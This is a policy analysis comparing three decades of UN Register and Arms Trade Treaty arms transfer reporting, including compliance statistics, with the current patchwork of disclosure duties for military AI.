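# What arms transfer reporting teaches about mandatory disclosure of military AI

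## The arms transfer registers and how they work

In arms transfer reporting, governments declare each year the conventional arms (weapons other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones) they have exported and imported. They report under two global instruments. The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms ("the Register") dates from 1991 and is voluntary. The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), in force since December 2014, legally requires the states that have joined it ("states parties") to report every year. A few regional bodies also run their own information exchanges. No comparable duty covers the artificial intelligence that armed forces develop, buy and use, so three decades of arms reporting are some of the best evidence on how well such a duty might work.

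### Why the Register exists

From 1925 to 1938 the League of Nations published a yearbook of arms trade statistics, and the last volume covered 60 countries and 64 colonies and other territories, according to *Arms Watch*, a study of the UN Register's first year by Laurance, Wezeman and Wulf for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The Second World War ended the series, and the Cold War prevented a successor. When Malta proposed in 1965 that the UN look into publishing arms transfers, 18 states voted in favour, 19 against and 39 abstained, according to the ATT Baseline Assessment Project's *Annual Report Guidance Booklet* (2024). SIPRI began compiling its own list from public sources a few years later.

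Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 changed the politics of arms transfer reporting. Laurance writes in *1991 Arms Trade Control Efforts and Their Echoes* that the foreign suppliers who had equipped Iraq's army included all five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) as well as Germany. Each government knew what it had sold, but hardly anyone had added up the total, and governments discovered how much Iraq had received only after the war.

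The British prime minister, John Major, proposed a UN register on 8 April 1991. He told Parliament it was meant to let the international community "monitor and control any excessive build-up of arms by a particular country" (Hansard 1991). Under a more ambitious American plan, pursued at the same time, the five permanent members of the Security Council would have followed common guidelines and warned one another before certain sales. They met in Paris in July and in London in October, but they could not agree on advance warning or on whether the guidelines should apply worldwide or only to the Middle East, and the talks lapsed in 1992. Laurance, who worked on the first draft of the Register, describes it as the fallback from that failure and suspects that having a fallback helped the talks to fail.

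On 9 December 1991 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 46/36 L, *Transparency in Armaments*, by 150 votes to none. Cuba and Iraq abstained, and China and Syria did not take part in the vote. The resolution identifies the danger as "excessive and destabilizing arms build-ups". Its remedy is for governments to publish what they buy and sell, so that neighbours have less reason to imagine the worst about each other. If one country's purchases do look alarming, others can see the pattern and raise it while diplomacy still has time to work. Diplomats call this a confidence-building measure, meaning an exchange of information, a notification or a visit that aims to reduce mistrust without limiting anyone's weapons. The Register sets no ceilings on arms, and the resolution reaffirms the right of states to acquire them for their own defence.

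It also leaves open what "excessive and destabilizing" means. The Assembly referred the question to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva, which spent two years on it without finding a workable definition. States therefore agreed to publish data without a common standard for judging what in it should worry them.

The longest-lasting dispute was over scope. A register of trade exposes countries that buy their weapons abroad but not those that build their own. Several developing states resisted the proposal for this reason, and an amendment of 14 November 1991, in the UN General Assembly's *General and Complete Disarmament* (1991), would have extended the Register to production, stockpiles and transfers of arms technology. As a compromise, the resolution "calls upon" states to report imports and exports but only "invites" them to add background information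 on their military holdings and on national production, meaning the weapons that a state's forces acquire from its own industry. The drafters meant to close this gap within a few years, but the Assembly's latest resolution on the subject, from December 2025, still lets states choose whether to report either item.

Paragraph 13 of the 1991 resolution similarly referred high technology to another forum. It asked the Conference on Disarmament to find practical ways to increase openness about transfers of "high technology with military applications". Software of military value was thus arguably on the agenda from the start. The chance for a stronger text was brief in any case. By June 1992, Laurance reports, most members of the expert panel writing the Register's procedures thought the resolution would no longer pass if the Assembly voted on it again.

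### What the Register covers

The UN asks states to report how many items crossed their borders in seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. The annex to the 1991 resolution defines most of these by measurable features. In that annex, a battle tank weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and carries a main gun of at least 75 millimetres. A warship displaces at least 850 tonnes, artillery has a calibre of at least 100 millimetres, and a missile has a range of at least 25 kilometres. Expert groups have since revised some of these descriptions, and armed drones are now counted in the same categories as combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

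Hendrik Wagenmakers, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the 1992 panel, gave two reasons for this list. The weapons on it are indispensable for surprise attacks and large-scale military action, and they are fairly easy to identify, define, record and monitor. The first five categories are close to those in a 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, so many governments already had practice in counting these weapons. The designers left out spare parts, components and upgrade kits. Laurance and colleagues concede that these items add to a country's military strength, but they would have been hard to track, and the designers wanted a form that most countries could fill in. The Register records deliveries but not orders, on the view that nobody can judge a build-up until it has happened.

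The UN began asking states to report small arms and light weapons (such as rifles, machine guns and portable missile launchers) later than the seven main categories, and it asks less firmly. It has invited these reports since 2003, and since 2016 it has used a formula known as "seven-plus-one", under which states "in a position to do so" report them alongside the main categories.

All reporting to the Register is voluntary, including reporting on the seven categories. A state with no transfers to report should still send a nil return saying so, because otherwise readers can't tell whether it transferred no weapons or failed to report. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which runs the Register, now accepts a "rolling" nil return that stays valid for three years. The UN has 193 member states, and UNODA (2026) counted 75 reports in 2025.

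### The two reporting duties of the Arms Trade Treaty

The ATT obliges its parties to control arms transfers, and reporting is one part of that obligation. The General Assembly adopted the text in April 2013, and the Stimson Center's *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (2025) describes it as the first legally binding global framework for the conventional arms trade. The treaty had 118 states parties in August 2026.

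Article 13(1) of the United Nations' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) requires each member state to submit an initial report on the laws, control list (the official list of goods that need a licence) and administrative procedures it uses to carry out the treaty. The report is due within a year of the treaty's entry into force for that state, which comes ninety days after the state deposits its papers, so a new member has about fifteen months from the deposit. After the initial report, the state must report new measures "when appropriate", which the treaty does not define.

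Article 13(3) requires each party to submit a report by 31 May each year on "authorized or actual exports and imports" of conventional arms in the preceding calendar year. The list of arms repeats the Register's seven categories and adds small arms and light weapons as a full eighth, making reporting mandatory where the UN only invites it. However, a state may submit the same information that it sends to the Register, and it may leave out "commercially sensitive or national security information". The text does not define either kind of information or assign anyone to review a state's decision to withhold it.

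The treaty requires its parties to control exports of ammunition and of parts that could be assembled into a listed weapon, and to take measures on transit and brokering (arranging deals between other parties), but they need not include any of this in their annual reports. Compliance with the reporting duty is also incomplete. By 27 August 2026, the treaty's secretariat had received 70 of the 115 annual reports due for 2025 (Nijs, 2026, *Status of Reporting*).

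An initial report describes a government's rules for arms transfers, and an annual report covers the transfers processed under them. A disclosure scheme for AI could require either kind of report without the other.

### One tank sale, from licence to database

Suppose a manufacturer signs a contract in 2024 to sell 40 tanks to a foreign army. Both governments belong to the ATT, and both report to the Register.

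The company needs an export licence before it ships anything. Its government must refuse one outright if the sale would break a UN arms embargo, or if it knows that the buyer would use the tanks for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Otherwise Article 7 of the treaty calls for an assessment. Officials weigh whether the tanks would contribute to peace and security or undermine them, and whether someone could use them to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime. They may ask the buyer's government for documents that state who will use the tanks and for what. They also consider whether some safeguard would lower the risk. If an "overriding risk" remains, they must say no. In this case they grant the licence in October 2024 and file a record, which the treaty obliges them to keep for at least ten years. (The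 importing state has no matching obligation. The treaty only encourages it to keep records of what arrives, although it must report its imports all the same.)

Thirty tanks arrive in the summer of 2025. The last ten leave the exporter's port in December and reach the buyer in January 2026.

The 1992 expert panel said that a transfer involves the movement of equipment across a border and also the passing of title and control. Tanks that an army sends to its own troops abroad do not count, since ownership never changes, but tanks that a foreign army takes over at a base inside the supplier's territory do, even though they have not moved. The panel could not agree on the exact moment of transfer and left each state to apply its own criteria.

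Both governments then compile their reports for 2025, due on 31 May 2026. On the Register's form, the exporter enters the category, the importing state and the number of items, along with the country of origin if the tanks came from another country. A remarks column has room for the model and comments, but many governments leave it empty. The ATT template is nearly the same, but the exporter also marks whether its figures show authorised or actual exports, and it may give a financial value instead of the number of items. The importer fills in the same form but names the exporting state.

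A mirror comparison sets an exporter's report beside the importer's, and the two can differ even when both countries report honestly. An exporter that counts tanks when they leave port reports 40 for 2025. An importer that counts them on arrival reports 30 for 2025 and the other ten for 2026. If the exporter had reported licences instead of deliveries, all 40 would have appeared in its 2024 report, because it issued the licences that year.

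UNODA publishes Register submissions in an online database that anyone can search. The ATT secretariat passes annual reports to all states parties, but posts a report on the public part of its website only if the government that wrote it agrees. Reports that stay behind the login are called restricted reports. To save work, a government can tick a box on the ATT template that lets the secretariat forward its report to UNODA for the Register.

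Even when every state reports on time, the information comes late. States do not have to report a tank transferred on 1 January 2025 until 31 May 2026, seventeen months later. If the manufacturer had sold the 40 tanks to its own country's army, there would have been no export licence and no foreign buyer to file a matching report, and neither instrument would have required disclosure of the sale.

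### Regional exchanges

Some regional arrangements borrow from the Register or go beyond it. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which spans North America, Europe and Central Asia, have exchanged annual reports on their arms imports and exports since 1998, using the Register's categories (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022, *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers*). The Inter-American Convention on Transparency in Conventional Weapons Acquisitions, in force since 2002, binds a smaller group of states in the Americas (17 as of about 2017). Unusually, it covers weapons from national production as well as imports and exports.

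The European Union's annual report on arms exports lists the export licences that member states have granted and refused, along with actual exports, across the 22 categories of the EU's military list. That list is comparable to the one that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states, use for their national controls. The last two entries on the Wassenaar list are "software" and "technology". Arms reporting can therefore cover more than hardware, at least where governments already license the intangible items.

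| Instrument | Legal force | Content | Audience | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Register | Voluntary, under a UN resolution | Deliveries in seven categories; small arms, holdings and national production by invitation | Public | Mirror comparison |
| ATT initial report | Treaty duty, once, with updates | Laws, control lists and procedures | States parties; the public if the state agrees | Other parties can read it |
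| ATT annual report | Treaty duty, yearly | Authorised or actual exports and imports in eight categories | States parties; the public if the state agrees | Mirror comparison |
| OSCE exchange | Decision of the participating states | Exports and imports in the Register's categories | Participating states | Mirror comparison |
| Inter-American convention | Treaty duty | Exports, imports and national production in seven categories | States parties; most reports are also online | Comparison with Register data, which the two bodies share |
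| EU annual report | Binding on EU members | Licences granted and refused, actual exports | Public | The EU compiles what members supply |

The last column has little in it. Verification, in the strict sense, means checking a declaration against evidence that the declaring party does not control, and none of these instruments provides for inspections. Governments have accepted inspections elsewhere, as in the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which combined its exchange of data with visits to count the equipment. UNODA's *Military confidence building measures*, a catalogue of what states have tried, lists exchanging data on arms transfers and admitting a verification mission under separate headings, and a state can agree to one without the other.

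### Military AI, and the question it raises

Military AI is AI that armed forces develop, buy or use for anything from weapons and targeting to logistics.

An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. For example, a soldier might launch a drone over a stretch of front, and the drone then finds and strikes vehicles by itself. A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a person, who decides. It might sort through satellite images and intercepted calls and give an officer a ranked list of buildings to approve or reject. A general-purpose model is an AI model built for many uses, such as a large language model. A defence ministry can license one much as a bank would, start by having it summarise documents, and end up using it to analyse intelligence or plan operations.

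The process a tank goes through fits the drone best, the targeting software less well and the licensed model least. If the drone crosses a border and meets the description of an unmanned combat aircraft, the exporter would enter it in the Register as one item. The form has no column for autonomy, so a software update that let the same drone choose its own targets would not change the entry. The targeting software might need an export licence in a country whose control list covers software, but it belongs to none of the Register's seven categories. The company may keep both the title to the licensed model and the servers it runs on, so the ministry gains access without the "title and control" that the 1992 panel looked for. If the company and the ministry are in the same country, the model also crosses no border.

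The UN has so far addressed arms transfer reporting and military AI in separate resolutions. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly renewed its call for reports to the Register and also adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

Whether arms transfer reporting could serve as a model for mandatory disclosure of military AI depends on which of its choices would still work for AI that states hold and companies supply, and on what would have to replace the rest. Those choices are who must report, what counts, where the data come from, who may read them, how anyone checks them and what readers do with them. Each has a record of success or failure with tanks and rifles.

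## What must be disclosed about military AI today

As of December 2026, no treaty or UN resolution requires a state to tell other states what AI its armed forces have. The most detailed duty on public record is in American law, which requires the Pentagon to tell a few committees of Congress each year which autonomous weapons it has approved. Governments have also made voluntary promises to be open. Several have passed AI laws with reporting requirements, but those laws exclude military systems.

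### The General Assembly's resolutions

The UN General Assembly first took up military AI as a whole in 2024, on a proposal by South Korea and the Netherlands. *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), resolution 79/239, affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. The vote was 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to gather governments' views. His report came out in June 2025 and was the first by any Secretary-General on AI in the military domain, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

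A government can answer a request for views with several pages on humanitarian law without naming a single system. The request behind the Register was much more specific, since it was for yearly figures in fixed categories.

The UN General Assembly followed up with resolution 80/58, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, on 1 December 2025. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the 2024 text, voted against this one, as did Russia, Burundi, Israel and North Korea. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American explanation, in which the United States warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

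That is a large claim about a resolution as modest as 80/58, which encourages states to address the risks and opportunities of military AI. Its main practical result was a three-day meeting. No state voted against the Register in 1991, although it asked governments for far more information. The United States seems to object to where such talks might lead, so it would presumably object more strongly to a proposal for mandatory reporting.

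The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. UNODA invited states, international organisations, the Red Cross, academics, campaigners and industry to discuss the Secretary-General's report, existing proposals for rules, and next steps. The United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary steps such as information exchanges. Russia rejected any binding measure, and the main point of agreement was that talks should continue.

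On 30 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and security, adopted a third version with 171 states in favour. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's texts in December. A dialogue could in time produce a reporting form, as expert work did for the Register in 1992. But by 1992 the Assembly had already decided that states should report and which weapons they should report on.

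A separate resolution of December 2025 uses stronger language on a narrower subject. The Assembly "demanded" that humans keep control and oversight of the command systems for nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and North Korea voted against it, as did Israel, which does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons. Most of the states whose practice the resolution concerns therefore opposed it. Assembly resolutions are not binding, and a large majority made up of states with little to declare is a poor guide to how much any state would disclose.

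### The 2026 review conference on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons have their own forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. They had discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years before their seventh review conference, in Geneva in November 2026. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons hoped to win a mandate there to negotiate one.

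Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference did not agree on a mandate for a treaty. It gave the convention's group of governmental experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. The parties put off deciding whether that instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The experts are to draft the substance first and then recommend one or the other.

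About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers the technology. Russia's procedural objections also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and the last session ran past 4 a.m. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement, while one diplomat from a country that wanted new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse".

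The conference left open whether to adopt a binding protocol on autonomous weapons or a non-binding framework, and a lot about disclosure depends on that choice. Parties to the CCW's amended protocol on mines must report every year on how they implement it, so a protocol on autonomous weapons could contain a similar duty. A non-binding framework could only invite reports, as the Register does. The experts' working draft already has clauses on sharing information, but they do not yet bind any state.

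Some observers and former military officers want states to consider a process outside the CCW. The ATT's supporters took a similar route after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the treaty in March 2013. They brought the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote within days. A treaty on autonomous weapons may have the votes too. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, reports the level of support for the Assembly's latest resolution. But a majority vote cannot make states join a treaty, and neither the United States nor Russia is a party to the ATT.

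Even a binding protocol would leave out much of the AI now used in war. Klare writes that American forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets during the air strikes on Iran from February to April 2026. Maven counts as a decision-support system as long as a person decides on each strike, so rules for autonomous weapons would probably not cover it.

### The REAIM summits and the Political Declaration

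Governments that wanted to discuss military AI more broadly have also met outside the UN, at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Dutch research centre HCSS (2026) lists three so far, in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Companies and academics also attend. About 60 states endorsed the non-binding document from each of the first two summits. The third was meant to turn principles into practice, and one might expect that to include reporting, but only 35 of the 85 governments present signed its closing document. The United States and China declined to sign.

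The United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the first summit and revised it later in 2023. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it. They have agreed to review new systems for legality, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their life and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. One measure calls for transparency, but only to a state's own defence personnel, who should be able to understand and audit the methods and data behind a system.

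The endorsing states also agree to make their commitment public and to release appropriate information about how they carry it out. This is probably the closest governments have come to a promise of disclosure specific to military AI. Like the ATT's initial report, it covers a state's rules and procedures but not what the state has. It sets no deadline or format and names no office to collect the information. Each government decides what is appropriate, so a state could publish one speech and say that it had complied.

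### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

The American rules on autonomous weapons begin with an internal order, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Under the January 2023 version, a military service that wants to build such a weapon needs approval twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, as must the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon is fielded, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The officials check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The deputy secretary of defense may waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

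Some weapons need no senior review, including supervised guns that defend crewed ships against incoming missiles and semi-autonomous weapons that engage only the targets an operator has selected.

The directive is public, but it does not require the department to announce the panels' decisions. Congress has since added reporting duties in its yearly defence authorisation acts. Section 251 of the act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to notify congressional committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The report must list the systems that senior officials have approved and those that have received a waiver, with dates, as well as those still under review. The 2026 act also requires the department to notify the committees of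 waivers.

The lists go to the "congressional defense committees", meaning the armed services and appropriations committees of the House and the Senate. Section 1066 does not require the lists to be published, so it gives the public and foreign governments no right to see them.

This duty reaches further than the Register or the ATT in that it covers weapons the United States builds for its own forces. It also has some force, because the same committees authorise and fund the department's programmes and can press the department over a late or thin report. But the department compiles the lists and decides which systems meet the definition, and nobody can check the lists by mirror comparison. A list of approvals will also tend to omit weapons that didn't need approval.

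An autonomous drone would appear on the list, but section 1066 does not require the department to report decision-support software or a licensed language model that helps a headquarters plan operations. Congress may still learn about both in briefings or budget papers.

### Reviews without reports elsewhere

Many other states have a legal duty to examine new weapons but no duty to report the result. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol does not oblige the state to publish the finding or disclose that a review took place, so outsiders cannot easily tell a state that reviews its weapons carefully from one that doesn't review them at all.

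The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol and publishes a fair amount about its own rules. Its Ministry of Defence issued a policy on the ethical use of AI in 2022. A longer directive, JSP 936, followed in 2024 and makes named officials responsible for managing the risks of AI. British law has no equivalent of the yearly list sent to Congress. When members of Parliament ask questions, ministers can decline to answer on security grounds. A House of Lords committee that examined AI in weapon systems in 2023 pointed out that Parliament's oversight depends on the information it receives, and pressed the government to supply more.

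China sent the CCW a position paper on military AI in 2021. It calls on states, especially major powers, to be prudent and to keep weapons under human control, but it does not describe the Chinese armed forces' own systems. China does have a working disclosure scheme for civilian AI. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must file certain services with the internet regulator, which publishes lists of those it has registered. The rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they exclude a model built for the army without needing a military exemption.

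| Instrument | Legal force | What a state has to do | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolutions on military AI | Not binding | Nothing; it may send views and join talks | Other states and the public |
| CCW instrument on autonomous weapons | Undecided; experts draft it in 2027 and 2028 | Nothing yet | Nobody yet |
| Political Declaration | Voluntary | Release appropriate information on how it carries out the measures | The public |
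| Additional Protocol I, Article 36 | Treaty duty | Review new weapons for legality | Nobody outside the state |
| US defence act for 2024, section 251 | Statute | Notify changes to Directive 3000.09 | Defence committees of Congress |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1066 | Statute | List approvals, waivers and pending reviews each year | Defence committees of Congress |

### Where civilian AI laws stop

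The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of many high-risk systems to keep technical documents, report serious incidents and enter their products in an EU database. Article 2(3) exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. Police and border agencies must register many of their high-risk systems in a section of the database that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read, but lawmakers chose not to extend this restricted register to defence.

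The preamble to the EU AI Act gives two reasons for excluding military AI. National security remains the responsibility of each member state under the EU treaties, and public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI used in lethal force. However, international law contains no duty to disclose military AI.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and to an army, the system stays under the Act because of the civilian sales. If an army's system is later put to civilian use, the Act begins to apply to that use. The exemption also refers to AI systems, while general-purpose models have a separate chapter. A developer that offers a large language model on the European market therefore still owes regulators documentation on it, even if a defence ministry is one of its customers. That documentation covers how the developer built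 and tested the model, but will include little or nothing about how the ministry uses it.

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. Parties also need not apply the convention to national security activities, but they must still conduct those activities in line with international law and with respect for their democratic institutions. South Korea, a sponsor of the UN resolutions, also exempts AI used only for defence or national security, as defined by decree, from its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026.

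The main public record of government AI in the United States is the set of inventories that federal agencies post online each year, listing how they use AI. The 2024 inventories contained more than 1,700 uses, from sorting benefit claims to reading medical scans. Guidance from the White House budget office in April 2025 exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies from listing their individual uses, and does not cover AI in national security systems. Counting is unlikely to be the obstacle to disclosure, because in October 2024 the Biden administration told the Pentagon and other security agencies to draw up a yearly inventory of their high-impact AI for use inside the government.

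### Companies and the White House Accord

Safety laws for AI developers could in principle require some disclosure about military AI, because the companies that supply it also sell to civilians. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new model and tell a state emergency office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

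Two provisions limit how much these disclosures could reveal about the military. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a developer need not assess or describe the dangers of what the Pentagon lawfully does with its model. Developers may also black out parts of their public documents to protect national security, although they must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. New York passed a similar law in 2025. A 2023 federal executive order required developers of the largest models to report to the government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

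The newest federal arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

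These commitments concern how a company controls its own models. Arms transfer reporting never had an outside auditor, and one with enough access might come across a company's military work. But the terms, as reported, do not require a company or its auditor to disclose which armed forces use a model or what they use it for, and a company that broke its commitments would not be breaking the law.

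The public does learn something about military AI from procurement. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop AI for national security. It did not specify what the models would do, beyond saying that the work would span "a variety of mission areas".

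## How many states report, and why others do not

The Pentagon owes its yearly list to Congress. The Arms Trade Treaty is a better test of how governments behave when they owe reports to one another. Of the 115 reports due for 2025, 70 (61%) had arrived by 27 August 2026, almost three months after the deadline. About 47 (41% of those due) arrived on time, which in practice means by 7 June because the treaty's secretariat allows a week's grace.

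Compliance with the one-off initial report is higher. Of the 116 states that owed one, 94 (81%) had submitted it, although Nijs, the secretariat official who presented the figures, gives 85% for the same counts. The secretariat has received only eight updates to these reports in the treaty's lifetime, so an initial report may describe a country's arms laws as they stood ten years ago. A one-off statement of policy on military AI would go out of date much faster.

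### Late reports and the apparent decline

States keep submitting overdue reports, so the reporting rate for any year depends on when the reports are counted. The table below uses figures from Nijs. The first count dates from the treaty's annual conference, normally held in August, and the current rate covers all reports received by August 2026. Nijs gives no first count for 2019.

| Year of transfers | Reports due | Rate at first count | Reports received by August 2026 | Current rate | On time, as a share of reports due |
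|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 72% | 53 | 87% | 49% |
| 2016 | 75 | 63% | 59 | 79% | 41% |
| 2017 | 89 | 54% | 67 | 75% | 42% |
| 2018 | 92 | 60% | 72 | 78% | 50% |
| 2019 | 97 | – | 75 | 77% | 38% |
| 2020 | 105 | 54% | 79 | 75% | 44% |
| 2021 | 110 | 57% | 80 | 73% | 44% |
| 2022 | 110 | 58% | 80 | 73% | 35% |
| 2023 | 112 | 57% | 81 | 72% | 46% |
| 2024 | 113 | 64% | 78 | 69% | 44% |
| 2025 | 115 | 61% | 70 | 61% | 41% |

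The reporting rate for 2017 has climbed from 54% to 75% as late reports have come in, some of them years overdue. Guatemala's report for 2017 came more than six years after the deadline and was one of 28 overdue reports that the Stimson Center logged in the year to October 2025. Another eleven arrived between March and August 2026, all from the Bahamas, Samoa and Seychelles.

The current rates, which fall from 87% for 2015 to 69% for 2024, are not directly comparable because states have had ten years to catch up on their 2015 reports and only about fifteen months for 2024. The first counts compare each year at the same age. They fell from 72% to 54% over the first three years and have stayed between 54% and 64% since. The first count for 2024 was the highest since the one for 2015. Nijs's counts from ten months after the deadline also rose, from 71 of 112 reports (63%) for 2023 to 77 of 113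 (68%) for 2024.

Punctuality figures need similar care. In March 2026 Nijs put the on-time share for 2024 at 65%, and in August he put it at 44%. Both figures count the same 50 states as on time, but the March figure divides by the number of reports received and the August figure by the number due. The August method is sounder because the March method leaves out states that never report, so its on-time share rises when states that would have reported late don't report at all.

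### Founding members and later ones

The treaty's growth explains most of the rest of the decline. In the first year, 61 states owed a report; by 2026, 115 did. Many of the newcomers had no established system for controlling arms transfers when they joined, according to the *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), a paper from the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting for the treaty's twelfth annual conference.

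According to the working group, the overall reporting rate for 2024 was 68% as of March 2026, but it was 83% among the 61 states that had owed a report from the start, or about 51 reports. The other 26 reports came from the 52 states that joined later, so only about half of those states had reported.

The original group's reporting rate has therefore fallen from 87% for 2015 to 83% for 2024, a difference of about two reports, and the 2015 figure includes some reports that arrived years late. If those 61 states had still reported at 87%, the overall rate in March would have been 70% instead of 68%. Nearly all of the 19-point gap between the rates for 2015 and 2024 exists because the states that joined later report less.

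That makes the decline in the reporting rate look less like a loss of faith in reporting. The number of reports rose from 53 for 2015 to 79 for 2020, but has stayed at about 80 since then, even though ten more states are now required to report. The rate will probably fall in the same way for any treaty, including one on military AI, that starts with willing, well-staffed governments and then spreads to others.

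Some of the states that reported in the first year have also missed or delayed later reports. The Stimson Center found that, of the 53 states that filed a report for 2015, 49 had filed one for 2023 but only 44 had filed one for 2024 by 5 October 2025. Austria, France and Hungary were among those missing, though they had submitted every earlier report. France, one of the world's largest arms exporters, had also filed its report for 2023 late. All three governments know how to fill in the form and have the staff to do it.

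### The states that have never reported

On the same date, 67 of the 113 states that owed at least one annual report had submitted all of theirs. Another 23 had submitted some, and 23 had never submitted any. Guinea, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had each missed all ten.

Twelve of the 23 states are in Africa and six are in the Americas. The UN classes 17 of them as least developed countries, small island developing states or both. None is a major arms exporter, so their failure to report leaves out few sales. It could leave out some important purchases, since the 23 include Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, Chad and Lebanon, where neighbours and aid agencies have good reason to ask what weapons are coming in.

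Poverty is only part of the explanation. Nine of the 50 states that reported on time in 2025, including Benin, Jamaica, Palau and Sierra Leone, belong to the same UN groups. Andorra and San Marino are rich and have never reported, though Andorra had missed only its first deadline. Some states also start reporting after years of failing to do so. The Bahamas and Guyana had been required to report since 2016 and sent their first reports in 2025.

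### The Register and the missing nil returns

The Register's numbers fell much further. It received 124 submissions in 2001, from about two-thirds of the UN's members. In mid-2022 the group of government experts that reviews the Register every three years found that only 37 states had reported on their 2021 transfers. By the end of August the total was 40. *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warned that this would be the lowest level in the Register's history if the total did not change.

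The count of 37 was made a few weeks after the deadline. By August 2026, according to Nijs, the Register's database held 62 reports on transfers in 2021, and UNODA's website had three more. Comparing the early count with the 2001 figure of 124 therefore overstates the fall. On the later count, participation had roughly halved.

Reporting has partly recovered since then. UNODA, which counts reports by the year they arrive, recorded 74 in 2023. For 2024, its yearbook gives 65, but its *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), a diplomatic note to all member states, gives 71, presumably because it includes late arrivals. The 75 reports of 2025 came from 39% of the UN's members.

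Most of the states that dropped out had been filing nil returns, which declare that a state has no transfers to report. Nil returns made up an average of 59% of submissions between 2000 and 2003. For 2020 they made up 10%, according to Holtom and colleagues. If the earlier average held in 2001, about 73 of that year's 124 submissions were nil returns and about 51 recorded actual transfers. If a tenth of the 65 reports now on file for 2021 are nil returns, about 58 record actual transfers. These estimates are rough because the percentages come from neighbouring years, but they suggest that the number of states disclosing actual transfers has hardly fallen and may have grown.

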